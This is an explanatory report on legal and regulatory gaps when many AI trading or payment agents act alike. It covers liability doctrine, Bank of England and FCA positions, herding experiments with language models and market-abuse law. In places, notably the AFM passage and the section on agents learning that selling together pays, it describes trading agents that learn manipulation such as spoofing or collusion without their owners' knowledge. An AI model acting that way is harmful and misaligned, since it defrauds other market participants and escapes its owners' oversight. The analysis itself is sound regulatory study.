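# Do existing laws cover harm from AI agents that act alike without breaking the law? Gaps in financial and consumer-protection regulation

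## What the question is and how the law assigns blame

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as trading, paying or moving money, without a person approving each step. A program that opens a savings account and moves money into it is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends the account is not. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents by who decides what. The user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means and revises them as new information comes in. An agent can also enlist other software, including other AI systems, and it deals directly with outside systems to make payments or enter transactions.

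Correlated behaviour means many agents doing the same thing at about the same time, whether or not they communicate. Reed and colleagues point out that agents belonging to different firms often run on similar models trained on overlapping data, and so may settle on the same strategy without any contact. Many small actions can together do damage that no single one could. If many agents sell the same bond or empty bank accounts at once, they can cause a market crash or a bank run. Correlated behaviour can also raise prices or leave a group of consumers whom every lender turns away.

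Each of those agents may have lawfully done exactly what its user asked. Financial authorities have only recently begun to consider whether existing law in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union covers the resulting harm. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in November 2026 that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and that trouble could follow even if each system works as intended.

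### What a legal case needs

Whoever brings a lawsuit or prosecution usually has to prove some combination of five things. The first is a prohibited act, such as trading on inside information. The second, often required, is a state of mind. In a fraud case, the defendant must have meant to deceive or been reckless about it, which US lawyers call scienter. The third is an agreement between rivals, which a cartel case requires. The fourth is a breach of duty, which negligence requires. The duty is usually to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The fifth is a causal link between what the defendant did and the loss, which anyone who wants compensation has to show.

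No rule requires all five. A cartel is illegal even if its members were careful, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without a guilty mind. In an essay on AI agents, Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reviews the main kinds of legal claim and finds a person "front and center" in each. That seems right for all of them except product liability, which fits less well because courts examine the product more than its maker's conduct.

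A hypothetical case shows how the five elements apply when agents act alike. A thousand investors hold the same corporate bond, and each has told an agent to sell if it estimates that the risk of loss has passed some limit. A news item pushes every agent's estimate past the limit. All thousand sell within a second, the price halves, and a pension fund that had to raise cash that day takes a large loss. Selling a bond is lawful, and nobody meant to move the price. The agents exchanged no messages, and neither did their owners. An investor owes the other holders of a bond no general duty to keep holding it. As for causation, no single order made the difference, because the price would have fallen almost as far without it.

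Courts already have ways to handle injuries with several contributors. Under joint liability, each company in a supply chain can be held liable for a faulty product. Better Markets expects this rule to settle disputes among an agent's developer, the firm that deployed it and the supplier of its data. But joint liability divides responsibility for a defect or a wrong, and the pension fund cannot show either, unless a court were to treat the wide use of the same model as a defect in itself.

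### Supervision and system-wide powers

Liability rules apply after a harm or an offence, but a regulator can supervise firms without waiting for either. It decides which firms may operate, tells them how to run themselves and checks that they comply. Reed and colleagues compare regimes for regulating technology and find that all of them require firms, in much the same way, to identify risks, install safeguards, monitor for failures and correct what they find. UK finance adds the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, intends to apply both to AI agents, as its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks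 for regulator* (2025).

A supervisor can therefore step in over a poorly tested agent before anyone loses money, but this power does little about the thousand sellers. Some of them may be private individuals, whom no financial supervisor oversees. The firms among them could each pass inspection by producing a well-tested agent, a sensible loss limit and a log of the agent's actions. Reed and colleagues argue that even duties framed as outcomes amount in practice to something like due diligence, because regulators are more lenient with firms that followed guidance and because even the best governance can only reduce a risk. They also quote a warning from *The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, that a change in a shared model can affect many firms at once, and that no single firm can see the effects until they have become an industry-wide pattern.

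Macroprudential powers exist to protect the financial system as a whole, and authorities can use them even if no firm has broken a rule. In the UK, much of this work falls to the Financial Policy Committee. Its primary responsibility includes "taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The committee therefore does not need to find someone to blame before it considers whether a market would survive a thousand simultaneous sales. But it does not compensate anybody, so the pension fund would not recover its loss. Reed and colleagues also observe that the existing instruments are aimed at human failures, not at failures that emerge from agents interacting. A "gap" in the law can mean either that nobody owes compensation or that no authority could have prevented the harm, and a legal system may have only one of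 these gaps.

### Two questions that look similar

Much of the writing on AI and liability concerns agents that break the law, such as a trading agent that learns to manipulate prices. Better Markets cites a 2025 Bank of England warning that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it without their managers' knowledge. In such a case there may well be a prohibited act, but it is hard to decide whose intention to attach to it. The difficulty with correlated behaviour is that the owners' intentions are clear enough but innocent.

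The other neighbouring question is who is liable when one agent, or one company's software, wrongs one customer. Courts have handled this reasonably well so far. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. Families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an AI model wrongly denied care to elderly patients, and a court let the case go ahead. Better Markets describes both cases and draws on the Duke University law professor Deborah DeMott for the underlying theory. On this theory, an AI system is a tool because it cannot be an "agent" in the common-law sense of someone who owes duties to a principal, and the company that uses it is responsible for what it does.

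Such a case does not become one of correlated behaviour just because it harms many people. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence. There were thousands of victims, but one organisation ran one system that did something unlawful, and ordinary law was enough to establish this.

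### The argument for a gap

The argument that law written for people leaves correlated harm uncovered has four steps:

1. The law makes people responsible for what they can know about and control.
2. An autonomous agent leaves its user with less knowledge and less control.
3. Even if every user must answer for their own agent regardless, each agent in a correlated event did only lawful things.
4. The combined harm is therefore nobody's responsibility.

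Reed and colleagues draw the principle about knowledge and control from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has both at the same time. With agents, knowledge and control are separated. The company that trained the model knows its common failures but not how a particular bank will use it. The bank knows the use but may never hear of the failures, either because its suppliers keep them confidential or because nobody has found them. Often another firm has adapted the model in between and knows only part of each. The agent may also tolerate more or less risk than its user would, and the reasons it gives for an action may not be the real ones.

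How far this weakens responsibility is debatable. Reed and colleagues suggest only that holding humans responsible on the basis of foresight and control "may become increasingly unworkable". Better Markets thinks courts will impose something close to strict liability, especially after a major failure, so that the firm pays for the harm its agent does whether or not anyone intended or foresaw it. A legislature could also enact that rule.

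Strict liability would not help the pension fund, because each of the thousand investors would answer only for one lawful sale that hardly moved the price. The case for a gap therefore rests mostly on the third step, and it would hold even if every agent were perfectly transparent and obedient. This is easy to miss because the literature tends to start elsewhere. The thousand investors got exactly what they asked for, yet Reed and colleagues open with the view that there is "clearly no regulatory difficulty" when an AI does what its user wanted and expected. They describe agents that converge and threaten a market only in a later passage on systemic risk.

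Knowledge and control also matter for the group as a whole. No investor can see what the other 999 agents are about to do, or stop them. The model provider, the company that trains the model and supplies it to those who build or run agents, may be best placed to know that its customers' agents will respond alike. But it does not normally know what the agents hold, and it does not control when they sell. A regulator may know the holdings, but usually only after the agents have sold.

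For centuries, frightened investors and depositors have rushed to sell or withdraw their money together, lawfully and without any plan. Reed and colleagues therefore cannot be right, as their claim stands, that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional and that competition and competition law deter it. This claim deserves less trust than their others. Sceptics can fairly reply that the problem is an old one, though AI agents may be faster and more alike than human decision-makers.

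### The Bank of England's change of position

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human to check every action an agent takes, and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". In trading, she said, agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. The question for financial stability was therefore broadening from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour.

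Until then, the Bank had relied on firm-by-firm supervision. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that firms' own risk management, together with regulation of individual firms, could help mitigate the risks of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions. In late 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, held roundtables at which industry participants saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, as Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports. Parliament's Treasury Committee, however, accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. Breeden rejected that charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, but conceded that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially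 rapidly". The Bank was already planning tests for herding among trading agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In her Sintra speech, Breeden said that authorities must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient. She was thinking of consent and liability for agents' payments as much as herding, and she floated measures such as market-wide trading halts without committing the Bank to any. Phoebe Seers, who covered the speech for Reuters, read it as a signal that AI needs bespoke regulation, and as a potential shift after years in which officials had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. The speech was more guarded than that, but it showed that a senior official had stopped presuming the existing rules were adequate. Business Quarter reports that by November the Financial Policy Committee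 was calling for safeguards to develop in step with the authority that firms give their agents.

The FCA has moved less. *The Mills Review* accepts that as AI goes from recommending to acting, the risks shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm. Yet it advises against rushing to write rules and considers the FCA's outcomes-based approach the right foundation. The FCA's guidance of November 2026 also works within the existing regime. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that the FCA told technology companies that calling themselves providers does not remove the need for authorisation.

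### How far agents are in use

Agents are common in finance by late 2026, but few of them have real freedom over money. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), an October survey that the Bank ran jointly with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives their answers:

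| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, including plans for the coming year | at most 9% for any one use |

The percentages are rough because the sample is small and the firms reported on themselves, but other evidence on trading is consistent with them. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from 13 November. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and warned that this could change quickly.

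She said that in shopping and payments, consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, with a human completing the purchase, but technology firms and payment companies were working to automate that step. Sinziana Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that by November the FCA was talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to UK consumers. By then, some financial institutions had begun to restrict automated third-party access to customers' accounts. Demand is harder to judge. In the FCA's *AI consumer research*, 16% of UK consumers used AI to support their personal finances, mostly to summarise, explain or compare, and willingness to use AI fell as its autonomy rose. But 13% of all consumers would give an AI real-time access to their banking data, roughly seven million people if the sample mirrors the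 adult population.

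## Why separate AI agents act alike, and what experiments show

The example of the thousand bondholders assumed that their agents would all respond to the news in the same way. Few agents trade or move money on their own yet, so nearly all the evidence on whether they would comes from laboratory experiments. The results are mixed, partly because agents can act alike for several unrelated reasons and each experiment tests only some of them.

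### Four routes to the same decision

The most discussed route is monoculture, the reliance of many firms or people on the same model, data or provider. Agents built on one model share its biases as well as its knowledge. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites research in which language models favoured shares in large companies and strategies that bet against the trend. Investors who let such a model manage their savings would all lean towards those choices without knowing it. Models from different companies can also resemble one another, because the companies train them on overlapping data. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which agreed on roughly 60% of their wrong answers.

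Agents that have nothing technical in common can still act alike if their instructions are similar. Evident's *Bank Full Monty*, a publication on AI in banking, gives the example of consumer agents that are told to find the best savings rate and could in theory all move deposits in parallel. The bondholders' loss limits are another example. An agent's seller may also supply most of its instructions, in which case customers who never thought about a loss limit will all have the same one.

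Agents can also act alike because they react to the same signal, such as a news item or a sudden fall in price, even if they don't share a model or have identical instructions. Ross and colleagues point out that agents from different model families will trade together if they run out of cash at about the same time or read the same commentary.

Herding is different because the agents influence one another. A herding agent follows others instead of acting on its own information. This can be sensible, since ten purchases by well-informed traders are evidence that an asset is cheap. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models the process mathematically, with illustrative numbers. In the model, deference to other agents multiplies the harm across the whole group. If deference also rises under stress, the agents begin to move together even without a shared outside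 shock. Hansen and Lee distinguish herding from collusion, in which trading software learns to coordinate with rivals for profit.

Fixing one of these causes may not fix another. For example, a bank that changes its model provider still reads the same news as everyone else.

### Why more agents do not average out the errors

Suppose that N agents each decide how much of an asset to buy or sell. Each decision has the same variance, s², which measures how widely it swings around its usual level. Any two decisions have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in perfect step. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, each equal to r times s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average decision:

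**Variance of the average = s² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) r]**

With 1,000 agents and r = 0, the result is 0.001s². One agent's excessive buying offsets another's excessive selling, so the average typically strays only about 3% (the square root of 0.001) as far as a single agent's decision.

With r = 0.3, the variance of the average is s² (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3), or 0.3007s². This is about 300 times the variance for independent agents, and the standard deviation of the average is 55% of that of a single decision. Averaging the thousand agents' decisions therefore reduces error only about as much as averaging those of three or four independent agents. Adding more agents barely reduces the variance, which is 0.37s² with ten agents, 0.3007s² with a thousand and 0.3000s² with a million.

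Ross and colleagues rearrange the same formula and call the part that never disappears a floor. They apply the formula only to what is left of each agent's trades after subtracting the agent's response to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The subtraction matters because agents that all buy an underpriced asset are highly correlated but also useful. On its own, the formula measures the size of the common movement, not whether the movement is a mistake.

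The formula also shows how much using several models could reduce the variance. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 correlation comes from a shared model and 0.1 from shared circumstances. If the thousand agents were split equally among four unrelated models, the average correlation would fall to about 0.15 and the variance would halve. Adding more models could not bring the correlation below 0.1. These figures assume that the models are unrelated. Ross and colleagues make the same assumption in their derivation, but their experiment gives some reason to doubt it.

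### Agents that ignore the crowd

Hansen and Lee repeated a herding experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The economists Cipriani and Guarino had run the original with 32 finance professionals in London and published it in 2009. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each participant can see all earlier trades and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. One participant trades in each of eight periods, and the price then adjusts.

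In the simpler version, the price fully reflects past trades, so it never pays to ignore one's own signal. The professionals followed their signals in 46% of decisions and the AI agents in 61%. In the other version, whoever sets the price does not know whether there has been any news and so adjusts it too slowly. After a run of purchases, the asset may be cheap even in the eyes of someone with a bad signal, and joining the herd becomes the best choice. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revision of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* and the slides that go with it, give these results for the second version:

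| Share of decisions | Professionals | AI agents | AI agents told when herding was optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herding would have been optimal | 39.5% | 36.6% | 81.5% |

Neither the AI agents nor the professionals herded much, though the agents herded less. The agents acted independently largely by mistake. In one session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, without accounting for the other trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought with either signal. All four models are several generations old, and a model that did this calculation correctly would herd more.

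In Hansen and Lee's experiment, telling the agents to act as professional traders who maximise profits for their firm was not enough to make them herd. They herded only when told outright in the prompt that herding was optimal at that point. The human participants had no such guidance, so the last column of the table is not a fair comparison with them. No trading firm could write that prompt for a real market, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. Firms still have a reason to push their agents towards herding, because the guided agents earned an average of 15 lire, the experiment's play currency, compared with 3.8 for the unguided ones.

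The revised paper also simulates prices over 100 trading periods. Ordinary AI agents brought the price to its true value faster than humans did. With the guided agents, the typical error reached zero even faster, but the average error never did. Three-quarters of the runs ended within 0.13 of the true value, but the worst ended 99.99 away because the agents herded around a wrong signal and never recovered. Rare failures like this matter more for financial stability than the typical run does.

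In one variation of the experiment, Hansen and Lee used red for the good signal and green for the bad one, reversing the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, buying on bad signals and selling on good ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the reversal. The agents running on the older model all made the same mistake without copying one another, so the result bears on monoculture rather than herding.

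### Agreement between capable models

Ross and colleagues tested whether different models agree. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

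Pairs of more capable models agreed more. General ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs on the first measure and 47% on the second. A single model's leftover trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. That implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, well above the 0.3 in the worked example.

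Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlation. Their evidence is weak because they list only two models from each of four companies. No more than four of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect. The 350-model comparison they cite attributes much of the agreement on wrong answers to shared architectures, which suggests that models' origins do matter.

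The link with capability is better supported, but it too comes from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. The leftover trades are also not all mistakes. A sensible reaction to an analyst's opinion would count as leftover, and better models may agree more often on what is sensible. The experiment therefore shows that capable models act alike, but not that they make the same errors.

### Shared information, true and false

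To find out when this similarity causes harm, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each run, all the AI traders used the same language model, and the other traders bought and sold at random.

As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely. With AI traders alone, the average gap between the two was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously. Acting alike helped here because the agents all had a roughly accurate estimate of the asset's value and pushed the price towards it. Ross and colleagues also report that the AI traders made the market less stable at its worst moments, even though they improved it on average.

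Then the researchers gave every trader, in every round, eight false comments claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25–30% too high. With AI traders alone, the average gap grew to between five and seven times that of a market of only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, so Sonnet's orders pushed the price away from the true value more often than towards it.

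The design made a bad result likely, because traders saw constant, unanimous comments with instructions to use the lower estimate. If everyone in a market accepts a markdown of 25–30%, the price will end up about that far below the true value. The experiment does show that language-model traders can accept a false consensus even when they have a correct estimate, and that a market made up of them then has too few traders betting against the consensus to correct the price. No humans took part, so it cannot show whether people would have been harder to fool.

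### Identical agents that disagree

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, reports an experiment that complicates the idea that a shared model leads to shared behaviour. Thirty AI investors in a mutual fund each decide whether to redeem (cash in) their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays up to twice the fund's strength, a number between 0 and 1, but the payoff shrinks as others leave, because the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. Each investor should redeem if the strength is below 0.5 and stay if it is above 0.77, whatever the others do. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do, as in a bank run.

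The researchers compared two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method in which the software keeps a running score for each action, and it had 500,000 practice rounds. The other was DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 language model that writes out its reasoning. All 30 R1 investors received identical prompts, with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed when the fund's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above that. The R1 investors split when the fund's strength was in the middle range. Some reasoned that the others would choose the outcome that was best for everyone, some that the others would play it safe, and some put the odds at fifty-fifty. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to make its reasoning diverge.

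Two changes to the game affected the two kinds of investor very differently:

- **A risk of default.** The fund could now fail completely, although its expected return was the same as before. The R1 investors compared expected returns and hardly changed their behaviour. The Q-learning investors redeemed almost everywhere, even when the fund was strong. Each default lowered the score for staying, and after that they tried staying too rarely to discover that it usually paid.
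- **Private estimates.** Each investor now had a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength. The R1 investors all adopted the same kind of rule, which was to redeem if their own estimate fell below a cut-off. With the strength at 0.55, they reasoned alike but acted differently, and 14 stayed while 16 redeemed. The Q-learning investors no longer moved as one, but they redeemed more than theory predicts when the estimates were imprecise.

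Inspecting the software would not have been enough to predict these results, because identical copies of one model disagreed, while programs that each learned from their own rewards all ended up with the same rule.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from the information they gave agents. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own private signal, so agents that trusted their signals made different trades, whereas Ross and colleagues gave all their traders much the same information, so those that trusted it made the same trades. An agent that never herds can therefore trade differently from the others in one experiment and like them in another. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make reactions to news more varied, but this holds only if agents have different information.

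Whether agents act alike also depends on the task. Good models tend to reach the same answer when a problem has only one that careful reasoning will find, but their answers can differ when they have to guess what others will do, as in the middle range of the fund experiment. The case of the thousand bondholders is the first kind of problem, because the news was public, each agent had a clear limit, and no agent had to guess what the others would do before deciding to sell.

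### From the laboratory to live markets

Experiments of this kind let researchers change one thing at a time and read the reasoning behind each decision. They can show that a behavior is possible and why it happens, but they cannot give the value of r for the bond market, because the agents mostly have the same goals and similar holdings. Real investors differ in both and can switch an agent off.

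Other simplifications may make the simulated markets look too safe. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, a dealer will always trade at a fixed margin of 0.5% around the current price. Real dealers can widen their margins or stop quoting when everyone is selling, which is a large part of how a sell-off turns into a crash. Ross and colleagues accept that the features they left out could amplify or dampen the effects they found.

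Data from live markets are also hard to interpret. Hansen and Lee point out that a researcher who sees many traders buy together cannot easily tell whether they copied one another or had the same information. They do cite one real-world study, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), which used ChatGPT outages to show that investors rely on ChatGPT enough to affect trading and market outcomes. This suggests that one model can already influence many investors at once, although most presumably still make the final decision themselves.

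The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The researchers will place portfolio managers built on language models in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. They will also look for the causes of correlated behaviour, examine whether stress amplifies it and explore ways to change it. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has yet to publish any findings.

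### How many banks share a provider

Figures on concentration among model providers are scarce. The most useful recent one comes from Evident, which found that 40 of the 50 banks it tracks had at least one use of AI that runs on OpenAI's technology. Most of these banks' AI systems could therefore share the same faults or tendencies.

However, a bank counts towards the 40 even if it uses OpenAI only to draft emails and runs everything else on other companies' models, so the figure is not a market share. To estimate the correlation that a shared provider creates, a regulator would instead need to know what proportion of trading, lending and payment decisions depends on each model.

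## Trading: market-abuse rules when no one manipulates

Neither the United States nor the EU forbids investors from trading alike. Both forbid market manipulation, which broadly means distorting a price or misleading other traders. Thousands of agents selling at once can distort a price, so whether their selling counts as manipulation depends on what each rule requires.

Suppose 5,000 households each hold $10,000 of the same exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that trades on an exchange like a single share. Each household has connected an AI agent to its brokerage account. At 11:00 a research firm publishes an accurate report that the fund's largest holdings are overpriced, and within a minute every agent has read it and sold. Too few buyers want $50 million of the fund at such short notice, so the price drops 8%, then recovers most of the loss by lunchtime. A retired teacher has a standing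 order to sell if the price falls by 5%, and the order goes through near the lowest price.

### The legal tests

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices trading in shares and funds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices futures and other commodity contracts. The EU has a single Market Abuse Regulation, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. These are the main prohibitions:

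| Rule | Forbidden conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Fraud or deceit in connection with buying or selling a security | Scienter |
| Section 9(a)(2), US Securities Exchange Act | A series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading in it | The purpose of getting others to buy or sell |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Using a manipulative or deceptive device | Intention or recklessness |
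| CFTC Rule 180.2 | Manipulating a price, or trying to | Specific intention to affect the price |
| Spoofing, US Commodity Exchange Act | Placing a bid or offer and meaning to cancel it before it trades | That intention |
| Article 12, EU Market Abuse Regulation | Trades, orders or other behaviour likely to give misleading signals or to secure an abnormal or artificial price | None for the main prohibition |

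### The sell-off under US law

Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which the US Supreme Court described in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Lower courts also accept an extreme form of recklessness. The households had neither, but the more basic problem with a Rule 10b-5 case is that nobody deceived anyone. Each order truthfully signalled that its owner wanted to sell, and this would be so even if the owner had foreseen the whole crash.

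Section 9(a)(2) comes closer because it covers real trades. The sales pushed the price down, and the fall triggered the teacher's sell order. But the households sold to get out of the fund, not to make others sell.

If the households had held futures instead, the CFTC would have to show four things to prove price manipulation: that the accused could influence the price, that they specifically intended to, that the price was artificial, and that they caused it. One household accounts for a five-thousandth of the selling, so it could neither influence the price nor cause the fall. The price may not have been artificial either, since courts call a price artificial when legitimate supply and demand did not produce it, and owners who want to sell are part of legitimate supply.

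The spoofing rule is the easiest to apply. It covers orders that the trader does not want filled, which excludes the agents' orders because they were meant to trade and did. The SEC has no separate spoofing statute but brings spoofing cases under its general anti-fraud and manipulation rules. In *SEC v. Cole*, from August 2025, a trader accused of placing fake orders in options markets settled and neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Thomson Reuters, 2025).

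Exchanges also have their own rules, some of which are broader. A rule quoted in CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2019) bars traders on the Chicago futures exchanges from sending orders "with reckless disregard for the adverse impact" on orderly trading, even if they deceive no one. In that case, the exchange's disciplinary panel did find deception, by a partner at a trading firm who had entered and cancelled large orders to mislead others. But a very large seller might break the rule just by ignoring the state of the market. A household selling $10,000 of futures would not break it, because its order would have almost no effect on trading.

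### The sell-off under EU law

Article 12 is more promising because a regulator can impose a fine without proving intention, although the EU directive on criminal penalties requires intention. The households' orders gave no misleading signals, but an 8% fall that largely reverses within hours could well count as an abnormal price. In *IMC Securities* (2011), decided under the directive that the regulation replaced, the EU's Court of Justice held that an abnormal price need not last for any minimum time.

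Article 12 is hard to apply here because it covers the behaviour of a person, and no one person's behaviour had this effect. The regulation's list of warning signs also suggests a focus on individual behaviour, since it includes the share of a day's trading that someone's orders represent. Article 12's provision on cornering a market expressly covers several people together, but only if they are "acting in collaboration".

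Article 12 also has a narrow defence. The trader must show that they had legitimate reasons and that the trade followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national regulator has formally recognised. Regulators have recognised very few, and selling on bad news is not among them. Ordinary sellers are safe mainly because they are small. If a regulator could attribute the abnormal price to a household, the household's honest reasons would not be enough under the text.

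### If the agents have learned that selling together pays

Now suppose the agents have learned from their results that when many of them sell at once, the price falls too far and they can buy the fund back for less. They start to sell on weaker news. No household asked for this or knows about it.

AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, explains how trading software could acquire such habits. A program that learns by trial and error may find that placing buy orders it does not want filled raises the price at which it can sell. It has no concept of misleading anyone and repeats the tactic because it pays. AFM adds that building in a constraint may not remove the behaviour, and that later training can weaken the constraint. (It also worries that such software could learn tacit collusion, which is mainly a problem for competition law.)

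If the agents placed false orders of this kind, those orders would be the deceptive act that was missing, and the US case would depend on intent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, finds it unclear who, if anyone, has the required state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decision. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but those precedents may not apply to a system that places and withdraws orders on its own logic. In December 2024 CFTC staff advised that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how the elements of intent apply. An owner who sees the pattern in the agent's logs and leaves the agent running would be much easier to prosecute, at least for recklessness.

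The US case is harder because the agents in the example place only real orders, and American courts disagree about whether purpose alone can make a genuine trade manipulative. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it can, but in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), another appeals court required additional conduct that injects false information into the market. A prosecutor would have to win that argument and also find a person who had the manipulative purpose.

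The change matters more under Article 12. One of its examples of manipulation is giving a misleading signal by placing orders "to initiate or exacerbate a trend". Selling to deepen a fall and then buying back fits this reasonably well, and the regulator doesn't have to show that anyone planned it. But the effect still comes from 5,000 households together, and it is doubtful whether agents that have never exchanged a message are collaborating. The regulator would have a better case if one company ran all the agents on its customers' behalf, because the regulator could then treat the 5,000 orders as that company's behaviour. This argument is much weaker if the agents come from many companies that happen to use the same model.

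### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known crash involving automated trading happened on 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the account from the official report that SEC and CFTC staff published that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

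High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon began to sell as well, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, and the fund company's program responded by selling faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and less than 1% of the buy orders present at the start of the day remained.

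The exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, many of them from retail customers' orders. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, which briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value.

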